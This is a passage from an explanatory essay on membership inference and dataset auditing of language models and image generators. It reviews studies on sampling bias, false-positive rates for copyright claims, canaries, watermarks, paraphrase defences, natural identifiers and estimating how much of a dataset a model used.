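The imputation objection applies less directly to attacks on representations, such as Song and Shmatikov's attack on overlearned attributes. Imputation needs the rest of the record, but their attacker sees only the representation of a hidden photograph or text. Without the representation, the attacker could only guess the most common value. Their attack on faces was almost 20 percentage points more accurate at inferring race than this guess, and the extra accuracy must have come from the representation.

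The comparison changes if an attacker who intercepts a representation also sees the model's prediction or knows the user's name, language or location. A fair test would predict race from those facts alone, then measure how much adding the representation improves the prediction. If the attacker already knows a patient's diagnosis, a representation of the medical record might do little to improve a guess about the patient's age.

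### Members and non-members that differ anyway

A membership test can go wrong in a similar way. If members and non-members come from different distributions, such as news stories from different years, a classifier can separate them just as well when the target model has trained on neither group. Splitting the data randomly before training prevents this, as in the large-scale study by Hayes and colleagues, but someone testing a model after its release can't do that.

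Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2024) tried to work around this problem in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, which tests whether a language model was trained on a whole document. They chose OpenLLaMA because its training data is public. Their members were books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and papers from the preprint server arXiv that were in the training set. Their non-members came from the same two sources but were added too late for the model to train on them. To make the books comparable, they matched the two groups by original publication date, between 1850 and 1910.

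The attacker looks up the probability the model gives to each token of a document, adjusts it for how common the token is, and summarises the results for the whole document. The attacker then trains a classifier on the summaries of known members and non-members. The classifier had an AUC of 0.856 for books and 0.678 for papers, while earlier attacks reached at most 0.57. The results were almost the same for OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Meeus and colleagues took this as a sign that smaller models are also at risk, but one would also expect this if the classifier had picked up differences between the two groups of texts, which don't depend on the model.

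Later in 2024, the same four researchers and two others examined this kind of sampling in a survey, *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024). They trained a simple classifier on word counts to separate the members from the non-members, without using any language model. Its AUC was at least 0.97 for the books and 0.690 for the papers, higher than the attack's in both cases.

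Words such as "ebook" were among the most useful for telling the two groups of books apart, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. After the researchers cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.889, partly because the books added later had less old-fashioned formatting and fewer racial slurs. For the papers, the clues included years in the citations. On WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia passages, years were again the best clue, and the AUC was 0.99. The survey counted at least ten new attacks that had been tested on data collected in this way.

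These results show that the tests can't separate signal from the model and signal from the data. The original attacks may still have learned something from the models, because an attack can pick up both. Random splits give more direct evidence. When the survey's researchers ran the document-level attack on papers from a random split of the Pile, a public collection of training text, it did barely better than guessing. Eleven attacks on shorter passages, run against a model with 6.9 billion parameters, had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54.

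Even with a random split, a non-member may look like a member because it quotes or duplicates text in the training set. Removing such non-members can bring the bias back, since the ones that remain are unusual. On computer code from the Pile, the word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.507 with the plain random split and 0.860 after strict removal of overlapping texts.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues also sampled papers close to the date when OpenLLaMA's training data ends, using those from the month before as members and those from the month after as non-members. The word-count AUC fell to 0.534, and the attacks again did little better than guessing. This method needs a reliable end date and a source that publishes steadily. A low word-count AUC also can't rule out subtler differences that a better classifier would find.

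### What proof would require

An author who sues a company needs more than an attack that works on average. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that such an accuser must show how rarely the attack would accuse an innocent company. If $x$ is the text, $D$ the company's training set, $T$ the attack's score and $S$ the set of scores that count as an accusation, the false-positive rate is

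$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[T(f,x) \in S\big].$$

The probability is over models $f$ trained on everything except the text $x$. To estimate it, the accuser would have to train many such models and count how often the attack flags $x$. Shadow models trained without $x$ are meant to provide this estimate, and they can do so for a small model with a known training set. For a large commercial model, the accuser has neither the rest of the training data nor the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

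One common substitute is to run the attack on texts that the model can't have trained on, such as recent articles, and count how many it flags. Even if old and new articles didn't differ, this would measure the wrong probability. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that has a loss of 0 on half of all models trained without it and a loss of 1 on the other half. Every other unused text always has a loss of 1. An attack that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag the first text on half of the models trained without it, but a test on other unused texts would show no errors.

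Sampling close to the end date reduces the differences between the groups, but Zhang and colleagues consider it too limited because it applies only to texts published shortly before that date. A company may have copied a website long before it finished collecting data. None of those texts would then be in the training data, even if many older ones from the site were. Some companies also add newer data after the official end date.

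Another proposal compares a published text with drafts that the author kept private. The model may have a lower loss on the published text because it is better written than the drafts. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because many Wikipedia pages mention Harry Potter. A test that compares the real book with a version that uses the other name would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the book.

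### Evidence that doesn't depend on retraining

The false-positive rate becomes easy to calculate if the accuser prepares before publication. A newspaper could choose one string at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible strings and hide it as a canary in the code of a web page, where human readers won't see it. Later, the newspaper ranks all the strings in the set by the model's loss and makes an accusation only if the hidden string is among the $k$ lowest. For an innocent model,

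$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

At most $k$ strings can be among the $k$ lowest for any given model, and the newspaper's random choice was independent of how the company trained this one. With 1,000 possible strings and $k = 10$, the false positive rate is therefore at most 1%. This bound holds only if the choice is truly random and the string is so meaningless that nobody repeats it elsewhere.

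The method can miss a model that did train on the page. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested attacks on artificial passages that researchers had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The best attack had an AUC of 0.704 when a passage occurred 1,000 times, but only 0.542 when it occurred ten times, so an author with a single web page may have trouble planting a detectable canary.

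Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks as evidence. A publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and slightly favours green words when preparing its text. A model trained on enough of this text tends to favour them too, and the publisher can calculate how likely the excess of green words would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which this worked even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

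The last kind of evidence they accept is verbatim extraction, in which the model reproduces a long passage of the text. If the accuser tries a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$, and the possible continuations $\mathcal{U}$ are all about equally plausible, the false-positive rate is roughly at most $|\mathcal{P}|/|\mathcal{U}|$. With 1,000 prompts and a billion plausible continuations, that is one in a million. In practice nobody can count the continuations, so the accuser relies on long, unpredictable passages and short prompts. Extraction also doesn't identify the source, since a model may have learned a famous passage from pages that quote it. Many training texts can't be extracted at all, and Hayes and colleagues found this even for the texts that were easiest to detect.

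### When the accused fights back

An accused company can challenge the auditor's evidence in court. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed that the attacks of the time often flagged non-members that closely resembled a true member. A company could run the auditor's attack on such non-members and show the judge how often it was wrong. Rezaei and Liu concluded that these attacks could identify a group of similar records that the model had memorised, but couldn't reliably tell which of them was in the training set.

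A company could also prepare its defence before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (January 2026), Ertan, Böge and colleagues describe a dispute between a prosecutor, a judge who can't see the training data, and an accused developer who may paraphrase texts before training on them. They call an attack robust if its score hardly changes when someone replaces a text with a paraphrase that has the same meaning.

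Ertan and colleagues built SAGE, a tool that paraphrases a document's prose but leaves headings, citations and code unchanged. It produces three candidates for each section and picks the one that best combines similar meaning with different wording. It measures similarity of meaning by comparing the features that each version activates inside a separate language model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on original or paraphrased texts from five collections, then ran nine attacks using the original texts. The attacks detected membership to some degree after training on the originals, but they performed much worse after training on paraphrases. Some leakage remained in certain fine-tuning set-ups.

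This weakness causes attacks to miss members, whereas Zhang and colleagues were concerned with false accusations. An attack that fails to flag the original wording is technically correct, since the model never trained on that wording. Ertan and colleagues still count it as a failure because copyright can cover more than exact copies. They conclude that membership inference isn't sufficient evidence by itself. They also point to a 2025 American ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no tests of the model.

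### Controls made after training

Most authors didn't plant canaries before companies collected their texts, so researchers have looked for ways to make a fair comparison afterwards. Their methods build on dataset inference, which combines weak evidence from many records to test whether a model behaves differently on a suspected dataset than on a held-out one. The held-out data must come from the same distribution, and few authors have such data.

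In 2025, Zhao and colleagues proposed generating the held-out set with which the suspected texts are compared. They train a language model on the suspected texts to write new endings for them, then correct for the remaining differences between real and generated text. The method relies on this correction to remove whatever the generator gets wrong. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) object that the method takes a lot of computation and still leaves some difference between the two sets.

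Their own method uses random strings that are already in the data. Programmers often post hashes, which are strings of letters and digits that a program computes from a file and that look random. Shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses have similar properties. Anyone who knows the format can generate new strings that were, in advance, just as likely to appear. The test works as follows:

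1. Find the identifiers in the suspected dataset.
2. For each one, generate 127 new strings in the same format.
3. Score all 128 with several membership attacks, and train a classifier to combine the scores.
4. Record where the real identifier ranks among the 128.
5. Test whether the ranks of all the real identifiers are spread evenly.

If the model was not trained on the identifiers, each is equally likely to land at any rank, so identifiers that cluster near the top were probably in the training data.

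Rossi and colleagues tested three Pythia models and OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, with 100 identifiers per dataset. They treated a p-value below 0.01 as evidence of training. All 31 tests on training data fell below this threshold, and none of the seven tests on other data did. Seven tests are too few to measure the false-positive rate, since a rate as high as 35% would still produce no false positives about one time in 20. The method's design, which resembles the newspaper's canary, is a better reason to trust it.

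That design depends on getting the format exactly right. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated strings that differed from the originals, for example in capitalization, the test produced false positives. The combined test also gave a surprisingly strong result on Stack Exchange, a collection of question-and-answer sites. Its p-value for the largest Pythia model was 0.0001, although none of the individual attacks had an AUC above 0.51.

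A milder form of the Harry Potter problem may also arise. People copy some hashes from site to site, for instance to check that a download is genuine, so a model could have learned a hash from another page. The test would then show that the model saw the hash, but not that it trained on this dataset. Many datasets, such as novels, may contain no hashes. For a collection of school mathematics problems, Rossi and colleagues replaced the numbers in each problem with new ones that still gave a consistent solution, and the test detected training with as few as 50 problems. It is harder to see what could be replaced in this way in a novel.

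### How much of a dataset did the model use?

American courts consider how much of a work was used when deciding whether the use is fair, so a yes-or-no answer may not be enough. An earlier method for estimating the share requires shadow models and known members and non-members. For one large image generator, a single shadow model would take more than 1,500 hours on a high-end graphics processor. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative for image generators that took 42.5 minutes for 1,000 images.

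They make a set of non-members by having another generator produce a variation of each suspected image. This generator must be of a different type from the target, because images from a similar one would look unusually familiar to the target. They also pass the suspected images through the compression step of the second generator, so that both sets have the same small artefacts. They then compute membership scores for both sets. If the model trained on a share $q$ of the suspected images, every score $s$ satisfies

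$$F_{\text{suspected}}(s) = q\,F_{\text{members}}(s) + (1-q)\,F_{\text{non-members}}(s),$$

where each $F$ is the fraction of that group's images scoring below $s$. Suppose, for example, that 40% of non-members and no members score below some value. If 10% of the suspected images score below it, a quarter of them must be non-members, so the model used 75%.

Łapacz and colleagues tried four ways of estimating the share on five generators trained on ImageNet. The average error was between 6 and 13 percentage points on the four that build images piece by piece, and between 22 and 28 points on the fifth, a diffusion model. Always answering 50% would give an average error of about 25 points if the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The error on the diffusion model was 7 to 10 points with real held-out images, so the generated images were the main source of error.

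The compression step didn't solve this problem, although Łapacz and colleagues credit it with removing most of the bias. In their results, it increased the average error in 15 of 20 comparisons and reduced it in four. They also left out the case in which the model used none of the images, because they say dataset inference already covers it. Their estimates tended to be too high when the true share was small, so a company that had used none of an artist's pictures couldn't rely on this method to clear it.
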